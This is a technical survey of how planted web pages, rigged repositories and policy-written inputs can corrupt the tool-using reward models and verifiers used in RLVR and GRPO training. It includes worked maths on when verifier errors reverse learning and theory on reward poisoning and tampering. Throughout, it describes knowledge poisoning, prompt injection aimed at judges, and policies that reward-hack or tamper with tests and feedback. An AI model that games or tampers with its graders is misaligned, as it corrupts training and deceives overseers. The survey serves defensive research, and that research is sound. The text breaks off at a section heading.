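# Attacks on the external sources that tool-using reward models and verifiers rely on

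## How rewards and verifiers use outside tools, and who can tamper with them

Developers improve language models by scoring their answers and adjusting the models so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For years, scorers used only the text they were given. Many now search the web, query a database or run code before giving a score. These tools let scorers judge answers they could not judge from memory, but they also make the score depend on web pages, software packages, test files and program output. An attacker who changes this material can change the score, and therefore what the model learns, without access to the model, the scorer or the training code.

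The attacker may be someone outside the project who plants a false page or a rigged coding task. It may also be the model in training, which writes part of what the scorer reads and sometimes works on the same machine.

### Training on scores

Researchers call the model in training the policy. It samples its answers randomly, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Each answer receives a number called the reward, which can come from a reward model, trained to predict how good an answer is, or from a verifier, which is any program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check sets the reward.

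*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes the check as a function $R(x,y)$ of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, equal to 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Training maximizes the average of $R$ over the prompts and the policy's own answers, so it rewards any answer the verifier accepts, including wrong answers accepted by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high reward without doing the intended task.

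A common way to turn rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

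Suppose the policy answers a maths question eight times and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update makes the words of the two accepted answers more likely and the words of the other six less likely. If the verifier had accepted all eight or none, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

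Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly every answer fails or nearly every answer passes, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A lone accepted answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while an accepted answer in an evenly split group gets +1. So if the lone answer was accepted by mistake, training reinforces that mistake unusually strongly.

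The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 answers to each question. Its verifiers for reasoning tasks were simple rules that compared a final maths answer with a reference or ran code against prewritten test cases. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this part of the training because it had seen policies hack them in large runs. But these rules need a reference answer or a test suite, and most requests to language models don't include either.

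### Reward models that call tools

An ordinary reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score from its weights alone. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is not enough, because the weights hold nothing about recent events and models of the time were poor at arithmetic. It notes that human labellers use a search engine or a calculator to judge hard answers. The paper's reward model, Themis, has seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Wikipedia-style lookup and Google search.

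Themis works in five stages. It writes a thought about whether it needs a tool, then an action that specifies the call and its arguments. The tool's result comes back as an observation. Themis then writes a rationale that combines the findings, and a final layer converts all of this into one number. Li, Chai and colleagues trained policies on those numbers, so a tool's output could affect a policy's weights.

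The tools helped a great deal on average. On the team's own test set, a 7-billion-parameter Themis trained on all the tools picked the better of two answers 93.3% of the time, against 75.6% for a reward model of the same size without tools. On translation, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9%. The exception was search, where accuracy on the Google questions fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. A version trained on search alone did improve, from 65.1% to 76.1%.

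Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, met a similar problem, also in a system that nobody was attacking. In their system, RewardAgent, a router reads the prompt and picks which checks to run. A factuality check finds the points on which two answers differ, writes search queries about them and judges the answers by the evidence that comes back. Another check extracts hard constraints such as a word limit, writes a short Python script for each and runs it on the answer. The final reward is a plain sum of these results and the score of an ordinary reward model. The evidence for the factuality check can come from Google or from the underlying model's own memory. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with Google, falling from 72.5% to 70.3% with one underlying model and from 63.2% to 62.5% with another. They suggest that irrelevant or noisy search results may be the cause.

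Later designs train the judge to use its tools well. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRM, a judge that compares two long answers. It calls a tool, adds the result to its context, decides whether to call another, and then names the better answer. It was trained with GRPO on about 27,000 pairs, in which a model had written the good answer with a reference document in hand and the bad answer without it. OpenRM reached 91.3% accuracy on new pairs, against 68.0% for a tool-free judge trained on the same data. The comparison favours retrieval, since the answers in each pair differ in whether the model had access to a document. Sources can also affect the judge through its training data, because an error in a reference document would pass into the "good" answer. Hu, Shi and colleagues use OpenRM to choose among finished answers and to select training data, so its verdicts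 affect a policy through the examples selected.

Two other judges run code instead of searching. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, which writes Python code, reads the result and continues reasoning, with at most three tool calls. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks maths solutions with two agents that can both run Python. A forward agent follows the solution from premises to conclusion, and a backward agent starts at the conclusion and checks whether the problem's conditions support it. The paper tests this method for picking the best of many solutions and guiding revisions, but not for training a policy. Both judges write the code they run and use no web pages, and the policy can influence them only through the text of its answer.

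*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies the tools used by 34 agent judges and finds that code execution and search are the most common. It also finds that these judges do not uniformly outperform good judges without tools on standard benchmarks, but adds that those benchmarks only partly test how well a judge gathers evidence.

### Factuality rewards that retrieve documents

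Checking facts in a long answer needs a different design, because a single answer can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper first released in 2025, built their reward on VeriScore, an existing method for measuring factual accuracy. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. The system sends a Google search for evidence on the claims, and the language model decides from the results whether the evidence supports each one. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support, the reward is

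$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

The first term measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds a fixed bonus when a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The last two terms are there because policies had learned to game a reward based on precision alone. The searches run live during training. Verification takes under five seconds per answer, compared with about two minutes for the original VeriScore.

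Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a simpler rule, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which checks the answer as a whole instead of splitting it. A retriever finds the eight stored passages most similar to the answer, and a verifier model compares the answer with them. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%; a VeriScore reward brought it to 40.6%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both rewards as its baselines.

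The passages in Binary RAR come from a frozen collection. Before training, the team ran a Google search for each prompt, saved up to ten pages, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three. The VeriScore reward in their comparison used the same saved pages. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to check misinformation in text and images, similarly replaces live tool calls during GRPO with results collected beforehand. A stored copy is faster, and nobody can edit it from outside once training has begun, but it keeps any false content that was on the pages when they were crawled.

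A planted page affects the two reward rules differently. The VeriScore rule counts support, so a page that backs a false claim raises the reward directly. Binary RAR checks only for contradictions, so such a page helps a false answer only if it pushes the contradicting passages out of the top eight or causes the verifier to misread them. Binary RAR is more vulnerable to planted pages that contradict a true answer, because a single one can remove the answer's entire reward. It also gives full marks to an answer on which the stored pages have no bearing, since nothing contradicts it.

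The policy also has some influence over the evidence the verifier sees. Binary RAR uses the policy's answer as the search query, so the answer's wording affects which passages are retrieved. Citation rewards give the policy more influence because it chooses the evidence. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a judge checks whether a statement agrees with the snippet the policy cited. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses live web search and a similar judge, and also checks that the cited items came from one of the policy's searches. This check blocks invented citations but doesn't establish whether the cited page is reliable. The stakes are small in that system because agreement between claims and snippets can contribute at most 0.06 of a total reward of 1.

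### Test harnesses that run submitted code

For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a test harness, software that runs a submission against tests and reports the result. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent this way at Microsoft Research. Each task begins with a snapshot of a real software repository. A language model writes a problem description, a reference fix and hidden tests, and the team keeps the task only if the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The policy then works on the repository with tools that read, write and edit files and run shell commands. When it stops, the harness runs the tests on the repository as the policy left it. The policy makes eight attempts at each task and is updated using a GRPO-style comparison among them.

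A test harness, unlike a fact-checker, has to execute what the policy wrote, so developers run agents and graders in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Isolation protects the outside world from the submission, but it does not by itself protect the tests. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies the agent's changes to a clean snapshot in a separate container and then replaces the whole test directory, so an agent can't pass by editing the tests. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, also restores the known test files. But *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that its grader trusts results produced inside a container that the submission can alter.

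The table lists what the scorer in each design consults and who could change it. The policy's answer is always part of the input, so the third column mentions the policy only where it has further or more specific influence.

| Design | What it consults | Who can write to it | Live or stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Search and lookup results, other services, code output | Web publishers, service operators | Live |
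| RewardAgent | Google results or the model's memory; output of its own scripts | Web publishers | Live search, when in use |
| OpenRM | Evidence from retrieval tools | Authors of the retrieved documents | Retrieved while judging |
| TIR-Judge, AgentV-RL | Output of Python code the judge wrote | The policy, only through its answer | Run afresh |
| VeriScore reward | Google results for the claims | Web publishers; the policy's claims shape the searches | Live |
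| Binary RAR | Up to ten saved pages per prompt | Web publishers before the crawl; the policy's wording affects the ranking | Stored |
| FrogNano's harness | A repository, its tests and their results | Contributors to the original software, the task-writing model, the policy | Stored snapshot, run afresh |

### One false claim, from web page to model weights

In a hypothetical case, a bridge opened in 1934, and someone edits a local-history page to say 1931. A policy being trained with the VeriScore reward gets a prompt about the bridge and writes four answers, each containing ten claims. In every answer, nine claims are true and well documented, and the tenth gives the opening year. Two answers say 1931 and two say 1934.

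Before the edit, a search for the opening year returns pages that list it as 1934. The verifier marks ten claims as supported in each correct answer and nine in each incorrect one. Without the detail and relevance terms, the rewards are 10/11 and 9/11, or about 0.91 and 0.82. The correct answers score above the group's average, so the update makes "1934" more likely.

The edit matters only if the search returns the altered page and the verifier accepts it. If the verifier then counts 1931 as supported and 1934 as unsupported, the rewards swap, and the update that used to train the policy toward the right year now trains it toward the wrong one. If the search instead returns pages supporting each year and the verifier accepts either, all four answers get the same reward. The policy then learns nothing about the date from this group, so the false version goes uncorrected.

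The size of the push depends on whether the training method divides by the standard deviation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues leave this division out, so each answer's advantage is only about 0.045 above or below zero. The standard GRPO formula includes it, which rescales any difference among the answers, so each advantage would be exactly 1 above or below zero, as large as in a group split evenly between perfect and worthless answers. In practice, other differences among the answers would dilute the effect, and GRPO usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. One group changes the weights very little, but the change remains after the page's owner corrects the page, and nothing in the weights records where it came from.

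### What an outsider can touch and what the policy can touch

Outside attackers act on public material. In knowledge poisoning, they plant false or misleading passages in a collection that a system will later retrieve from. In prompt injection, they write text that a model obeys as if it were an instruction, such as a line on a web page that tells any automated reader to approve the claim. Prompt injection is among the risks that You, Cai and colleagues list for giving judges search engines and databases. Outsiders can also attack code, through a software package or a public repository that later becomes a training task.

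Such an attacker normally cannot see the training prompts, the verifier's queries or its verdicts, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Some projects use public data, though. Binary RAR took its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and FrogNano drew its repositories from two published datasets. Anyone could read those collections and make a fair guess at what a similar project will use next. Researchers who test such attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted claims or tasks, on which the attacker gets the intended verdict.

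The policy controls some of what the verifier uses, though it normally cannot rewrite an encyclopedia. Policy-controlled input is anything the verifier reads or runs that the policy wrote or could change, including the answer, its citations, files in the sandbox and sometimes the policy's recorded actions. *Gaia2* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning experiment in which a policy began putting strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the judge model to accept failed attempts.

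The policy also gets constant feedback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained purely by reinforcement learning, produced 512 scored answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. If one answer in 100,000 happened to exploit a flaw in the verifier, a run of that length would produce about fifty such answers, and each could earn a positive advantage and make the next more likely. The model doesn't need to intend this. It may reason openly about how to fool its grader, but the update works the same way whether or not it does. Unlike an outside attacker, the policy can arrive at an exploit with no goal beyond the reward signal, and it has much more information about what that signal favours.

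Tampering by the policy and tampering by outsiders can overlap. A policy with unrestricted internet access could in principle post text that its verifier later finds, and an outsider's planted instruction could reach the verifier because the policy quoted it.

### Corrupted sources and mistaken verifiers

Verifiers can give wrong verdicts even when nobody has tampered with a source, because they sometimes misread sound evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with rewards for well-cited answers, and people rechecked a sample of its judge model's decisions. The judge was right on 95.1% of 164 citation checks, which leaves about eight errors with no attacker involved. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) assembled 1,248 decisions about whether a source is relevant and supports a claim, some with deliberately misleading citations. The judge models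 disagreed on 378 of them, and someone had to settle the label. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, is the usual measure of the more dangerous kind of mistake.

One way to tell a bad source from a flawed verifier is to give the verifier correct evidence. If the verdict changes, the source was at fault. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows both faults in a setting where models explain decisions made under machine-readable rules and an exact checker provides the ground truth. One verifier decided 10.1% of 124,416 cases wrongly because its outdated rulebook was missing a single rule, with no attacker involved. Another checked only whether the final decision was right, so it chose between faithful and unfaithful explanations no better than chance, and a more current rulebook would not have helped.

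*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) brings together earlier studies suggesting that training tolerates scattered errors better than systematic ones. A planted page tends to cause systematic errors, because every answer that repeats its claim meets the same false support. A verifier that reads more accurately may not solve this, since it will faithfully report the falsehood in its source. Prompt injection requires both a tampered page and a verifier that treats text it was supposed to evaluate as a command, so either a clean page or a more robust verifier would stop it.

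## Theory: when a wrong verdict changes what a model learns

GRPO compares a policy's answers to the same prompt, so a verifier's mistake affects training only if it changes how one answer scores relative to the others. A short calculation gives the size of this effect and the amount of tampering needed to reverse the direction of training.

### How verifier errors enter the update

Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are correct. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $t$, its true positive rate, and a wrong one with probability $f$, its false positive rate. Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0, so the average reward is $pt+(1-p)f$. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation for now, a correct answer's expected advantage is its own expected reward minus that average:

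$$t - [pt+(1-p)f] = (1-p)(t-f)$$

The same subtraction gives a wrong answer $-p(t-f)$. (In a real group the average includes the answer itself, which makes both figures smaller by one part in eight when there are eight answers. The examples here ignore that.)

The verifier's quality affects the average update only through $t-f$, which statisticians call Youden's index. If $t-f$ is positive, training makes correct answers more likely. If it is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the updates have no average direction. If it is negative, training makes the policy worse.

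Suppose an attacker tampers with the sources so that each verdict is inverted with probability $a$. A correct answer then passes with probability $t(1-a)+(1-t)a$, and a wrong one with probability $f(1-a)+(1-f)a$. These probabilities differ by $(1-2a)(t-f)$, so learning reverses once $a$ exceeds one half.

If a policy is right 70% of the time and its verifier has $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, a correct answer has an expected advantage of $0.3 \times 0.9 = +0.27$ with clean sources. An attacker who inverts three verdicts in four makes the factor $1-2a$ equal to $-0.5$, so the advantage becomes $-0.135$. Training then pushes the policy away from the right answer at half the speed it previously pushed towards it.

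This attacker makes the verifier accept wrong answers and also reject right ones. Doing only one of these is much less effective. If the attacker can create support for wrong answers but can't get right ones rejected, $t-f$ falls to $0.9-0.95a$, which stays positive until the attack succeeds on about 95% of wrong answers. An attacker who can only get right answers rejected would likewise have to succeed on about 95% of them.

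Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these advantages but not their sign. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the gap between a correct and a wrong answer becomes $(t-f)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, +0.27 becomes about +0.58 and −0.135 becomes about −0.27.

### One planted falsehood among other mistakes

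An attacker who has edited one web page is unlikely to invert most verdicts on a question. A more realistic attacker wants the verifier to accept one particular falsehood and doesn't care about its other verdicts. The calculation still works if each kind of answer has its own acceptance rate. An answer's expected advantage is then its acceptance rate minus the average acceptance rate over all the policy's answers.

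Suppose half of the policy's answers are true, 10% repeat a falsehood that the attacker has planted, and 40% contain other errors. The verifier accepts the true answers and the planted falsehood with probability 0.95 and the other errors with probability 0.05. The average acceptance probability is $0.475+0.095+0.02=0.59$. Relative to that average, true answers and the planted falsehood both get +0.36, and the other errors get −0.54.

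Training therefore reinforces each copy of the falsehood as strongly as each true answer. The verifier rejects no more true answers than before, so checking only whether it still recognizes correct answers would not reveal the problem. The overall error rates also look tolerable. The verifier accepts 95% of true answers and 23% of wrong ones, so $t-f$ is still 0.72.

The table compares this with a clean verifier and with one that has the same overall error rates but spreads its mistakes evenly over all wrong answers.

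| Kind of answer | Share | Clean sources | One falsehood planted | Same error rate, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | +0.45 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Planted falsehood | 10% | −0.45 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| Other errors | 40% | −0.45 | −0.54 | −0.36 |

In the last two columns, the true answers get the same push, and measuring $t$ and $f$ would not distinguish the two verifiers. But training with one verifier removes the falsehood, while training with the other teaches it.

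In the mathematical model that Rad and colleagues use, plain GRPO favours whichever accepted answer is already the most common, even when accepted answers get equal advantages. Given enough time, that answer crowds out the others. Here the true answer starts out five times as common as the false one, so it would eventually take over, but the false one would do so if their starting shares were swapped. They also analyse a variant that penalizes each step's distance from the current policy, which keeps the ratio between two equally accepted answers constant. The other errors would die out, and the false answer would settle at one answer in six, up from one in ten. Under either version, an attacker does best by getting the verifier to accept a mistake the policy already makes often.

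Hard questions are the most vulnerable. Suppose only 2% of answers are true, 10% repeat the planted falsehood and 88% contain other errors. The average acceptance rate is 0.158, so the falsehood's advantage is +0.79, and dividing by the standard deviation raises it to about +2.2. A true answer would get the same advantage, but the policy produces the falsehood five times as often.

### Random errors slow learning and repeatable errors steer it

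A random mistake can reinforce a wrong answer too. But the verifier will probably reject that answer the next time the policy gives it, and over thousands of samples the mistaken updates cancel, leaving a smaller $t-f$. Inverting a random quarter of the verdicts in the first example cuts the advantage from +0.27 to +0.135, so the policy learns in the right direction at half the speed. The mistaken updates caused by a planted page don't cancel, because they all move the policy in the same direction.

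In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish between random and systematic verifier errors. An error is random if, once you know whether an answer is correct, nothing else about the question or the answer affects the chance of a wrong verdict. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. They call a systematic false acceptance exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. They interpret the evidence as showing that whether the policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

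False acceptances and false rejections also affect training differently. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* (2026) finds in controlled arithmetic tasks that systematic false rejections have similar effects to random noise, whereas systematic false acceptances can do more harm. The algebra suggests why. Suppose a planted contradiction makes the verifier in the first example reject every true answer, while it still accepts 5% of wrong ones. Then $t-f$ is only −0.05, and a true answer's advantage is −0.015. Training on that question nearly stops but doesn't favour any particular falsehood, whereas a false acceptance gives the policy a specific wrong answer to converge on.

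Real errors don't always fit into one class. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an answer checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same question, though they note that the question's difficulty may explain part of the correlation. Much of the theory of noisy rewards assumes that errors are independent once correctness is known. Errors from a shared source can violate that assumption.

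### The policy has to produce the answer first

GRPO can only score answers that the policy has sampled. In Rad and colleagues' model, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however the verifier would have scored it. They present this as a limit on what RLVR can teach, and it also limits what an attacker can teach. For example, a page stating that a bridge opened in 1931 has no effect on training if the policy never writes 1931.

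Language models give almost any string some small probability, so how often the policy gives an answer matters more in practice than whether it can. If a falsehood makes up 10% of the policy's answers, a group of eight answers contains it at least once 57% of the time. At 1% that drops to about 8%, and at 0.1% to under 1%. An outside attacker who can't see the policy's answers has to guess its common mistakes, perhaps by questioning a public model from the same family.

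The limit does not always hold. A policy that searches the web while writing its answer may read the planted page and copy the false claim, and the page then also serves as apparent confirmation. The theoretical model also gives each kind of answer its own probability, whereas a real network shares its weights across all of them. Reinforcing one answer can therefore make similar answers to other prompts more likely, including some that the policy had never sampled.

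### Why an average attack rate doesn't give the value of $a$

Checking whether a published attack success rate exceeds one half usually doesn't show whether $a$ does, because the published rate is an average over many claims and $a$ applies to a single claim.

Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time overall. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success on every claim, the factor $1-2a$ is 0.2 for all of them. The advantage of a correct answer in the first example drops from +0.27 to +0.054, and the policy slowly learns the truth about every claim. If the attack instead always works on 40% of the claims and never on the rest, the average advantage is still +0.054, but the policy learns the truth about 60% of the claims and the opposite about the other 40%, both at full speed.

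The second case probably better describes a stored collection of pages, where answers that make the same claim tend to get the same verdict. For many claims, $a$ will then be close to 0 or 1. Estimating $a$ would take repeated trials on each claim, with different answers from the policy.

The two numbers may measure different things. In the formula, $a$ is the chance that a verdict flips, whether the answer is right or wrong. An experiment with planted false pages may measure only how often a false claim passes, and not how often a true claim is rejected.

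### Learning from a noisy verifier

Most formal work on imperfect verifiers concerns random errors. Rad and colleagues describe training on one prompt by an equation for $w$, the share of wrong answers. In its simplest form it is

$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $s$ is training time and $\eta$ sets the step size. Everything on the right except $t-f$ is positive, so the sign of $t-f$ alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. The last factors make progress slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

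They conclude that noise affects "rate, not fate". As long as $t-f$ is positive, training with a noisy verifier reaches the same end point as training with a perfect one, but more slowly. With $t-f=0.5$, it takes roughly twice as many steps. They tested the predicted reversal by flipping verdicts at random on Python tasks, and accuracy collapsed when $t-f$ was slightly negative.

The conclusion assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, that updates are small, and that no penalty ties the policy to a reference model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference. That point depends on $t-f$, so noise lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. The penalty also limits the damage from a misleading verifier by keeping the policy from going all the way to wrong answers, but it can't make the verifier useful.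 The claim about speed is also in some doubt, because *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) reports that the accuracy gap persists under substantial extra compute in small models.

If developers know the error rates, they can try to correct for them. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel with one rate for false acceptances and another for false rejections. Their "backward" correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with a value whose average equals the true reward. In the notation used here, that value is

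$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{t-f}$$

With $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, an accepted answer earns about 1.06 and a rejected one about −0.06. The method needs both rates and becomes unstable as $t-f$ approaches zero. Gupta and Joshi say that a second, "forward" correction needs only the false-rejection rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) likewise models corruption as random flips, estimates their probability and removes the resulting bias.

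None of this removes a planted falsehood. The backward correction shifts and scales every answer's reward in the same way, so two answers with equal acceptance rates still have equal advantages afterwards. In the example with three kinds of answer, using the verifier's usual error rates would change the advantages from +0.36, +0.36 and −0.54 to +0.40, +0.40 and −0.60, so the model would learn the falsehood slightly faster. To correct the falsehood, a developer would need to know the false positive rate for that specific claim, and anyone who knew that could fix the verdict directly. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either correction against errors that a policy can exploit, and that the mean-field analysis of random errors has no counterpart yet for exploitable errors under GRPO-style training.

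### Attackers who set the reward directly

An older line of theory, mostly about agents in small simulated worlds, studies attackers who deliberately change the reward itself to make the learner adopt a particular target policy. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) ask how large these changes must be. Their learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action, and their attacker can raise or lower each reward by at most $\Delta$.

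If $\Delta$ is below one threshold, the learner still learns the correct policy, and if it is above another, the attacker can force the target policy. Both thresholds grow with the gap in value between the best action and its rivals, so tasks with a clearly best action are harder to poison. They also depend on the weight the learner gives to later rewards. When an answer gets one score and nothing follows, the threshold for forcing one answer over another is half the gap between them, because the attacker can both lower the good answer's reward and raise the bad one's. With a perfect verifier that gap is 1, so the threshold is one half, which matches the tipping point for inverted verdicts.

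Zhang and colleagues also compare adaptive attackers, who can see the learner's estimates, with non-adaptive attackers, who can't. A fixed web page is a non-adaptive attack. Under certain conditions, an adaptive attacker succeeds in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the environment, whereas their non-adaptive attack can take exponentially many.

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that works even if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. The attacker meets a series of learners and gives the first ones coin-flip rewards, which leads them to explore everything. The attacker watches them to learn how the environment works, then lowers later learners' rewards for all actions except the target ones. This takes nearly as little tampering as the best known attack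 with full information. An efficient learner soon stops trying the actions that the attacker would have to penalize, so a better learning algorithm reduces the tampering needed.

Some tasks resist this kind of attack whatever the attacker knows. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study linear decision processes, where each action's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features. The attacker chooses new weights but must leave the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards once the learner takes only those actions. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the largest margin by which any permitted weights make the target action better than every alternative, in every situation that the target policy reaches. They prove that an attack can succeed with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes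 if and only if $\epsilon^*$ is positive.

An attack can be impossible when two actions are too closely related for the attacker to change the reward of one alone. For example, suppose the target action has features (0.5, 0) and a reward of 0.3, and the only alternative has features (1, 0). Any weights that keep the target's reward at 0.3 give the alternative a reward of 0.6, so the attacker can't make the target look better than the alternative, and $\epsilon^*$ is −0.3.

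These theorems assume an attacker with much more control than someone who writes a web page, who influences only some of the verifier's evidence. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker still observes every action and edits every reward, and the proof by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues covers an attacker with full knowledge of the environment. Language models also aren't linear decision processes, so the resistance result is not guaranteed to hold for them. But a verifier that looks up each claim separately seems to offer little resistance of this kind, since a false page about one bridge need not affect the verdict on any other bridge.

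### Corrupted rewards and independent observers

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what an agent can do if it knows that its rewards may be false. The agent moves among states that each have a true reward between 0 and 1, but in corrupt states it observes a different number. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

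Their first result is that no learner can do well in every case if the corruption is unlimited. For any world, imagine a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$ and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so it can't do well in both. The worst-case loss of any strategy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

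An agent can lose almost all the available reward even when only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments with at most two corrupt states, in which the agent can reach any state and good rewards are plentiful. With 100 states at risk of corruption, an agent that reasons about possible corruption and tries to maximize the true reward can still have an average loss approaching 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false.

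The remedy, called decoupled feedback, is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, in which case a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, three observing states are enough if one may be corrupt, and five are enough if two may be.

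A verifier that compares several web pages does something similar, but the theorem requires a known limit on how many observers (here, pages) are corrupt, and every uncorrupted observer must report the truth or nothing. Ten sites that copied one article do not provide ten independent checks, and an attacker who edits the original before they copy it corrupts all ten.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to an agent that can tamper with its own feedback. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent executes one and asks for feedback on the other, and training uses only that feedback. If the executed action tampers with the feedback channel by adding a fixed bonus to every score, the bonus is credited to the other action. Because the two actions were drawn independently, the bonus favours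 no action and on average drops out of the update. In a 3D simulation, a standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and an agent trained this way in 6%, the same as an agent whose rewards could not be corrupted.

The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the feedback for every action. GRPO has a limited form of this protection, since subtracting the group's average removes any bonus that all the answers share. It doesn't remove a bonus that only one answer receives, for example because the model altered the tests in that answer's sandbox. A planted page violates the assumption because it raises the scores of answers that say 1931 but not those that say 1934.

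### Two worlds with the same evidence

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes an argument similar to the mirror-world argument. It concerns AI agents that act on messages, such as an email assistant reading that a department head has approved a refund. The approval is real in one world and forged by an attacker in the other, but everything the agent can see or check is the same. Whatever rule the agent follows, it must carry out the request with the same probability $q$ in both worlds. It therefore carries out the forged request with probability $q$ and refuses the real one with probability $1-q$. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

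The proof also applies to a verifier if "act" means "accept the answer". Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 in the honest world. In the forged world it opened in 1934, but an attacker has produced exactly the evidence that the honest world would contain. Because the evidence is the same in both worlds, each answer has the same chance in both of being accepted and rewarded. A policy that starts from the same weights therefore gets the same training in both worlds and learns "1931" in both.

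The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It applies only if two such worlds exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't prove they exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the attacker can forge and what the system can check. One more piece of evidence that the attacker can't control may be enough to tell the worlds apart. For the bridge, it could be a copy of the page archived before the edit, or a 1934 newspaper report of the opening.

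## Experiments that plant false evidence for a verifier to find

Automated fact-checkers do almost the same job as the factuality rewards described earlier. They take a claim, retrieve evidence and decide whether the evidence supports it. Researchers have attacked several of these fact-checkers by planting false passages, and the results are the closest available evidence on how often an outsider could flip the verdict of a verifier that searches. The researchers did not train a policy on the verdicts, so the results only cover whether false passages lead to wrong verdicts.

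### Passages written to compete with true evidence

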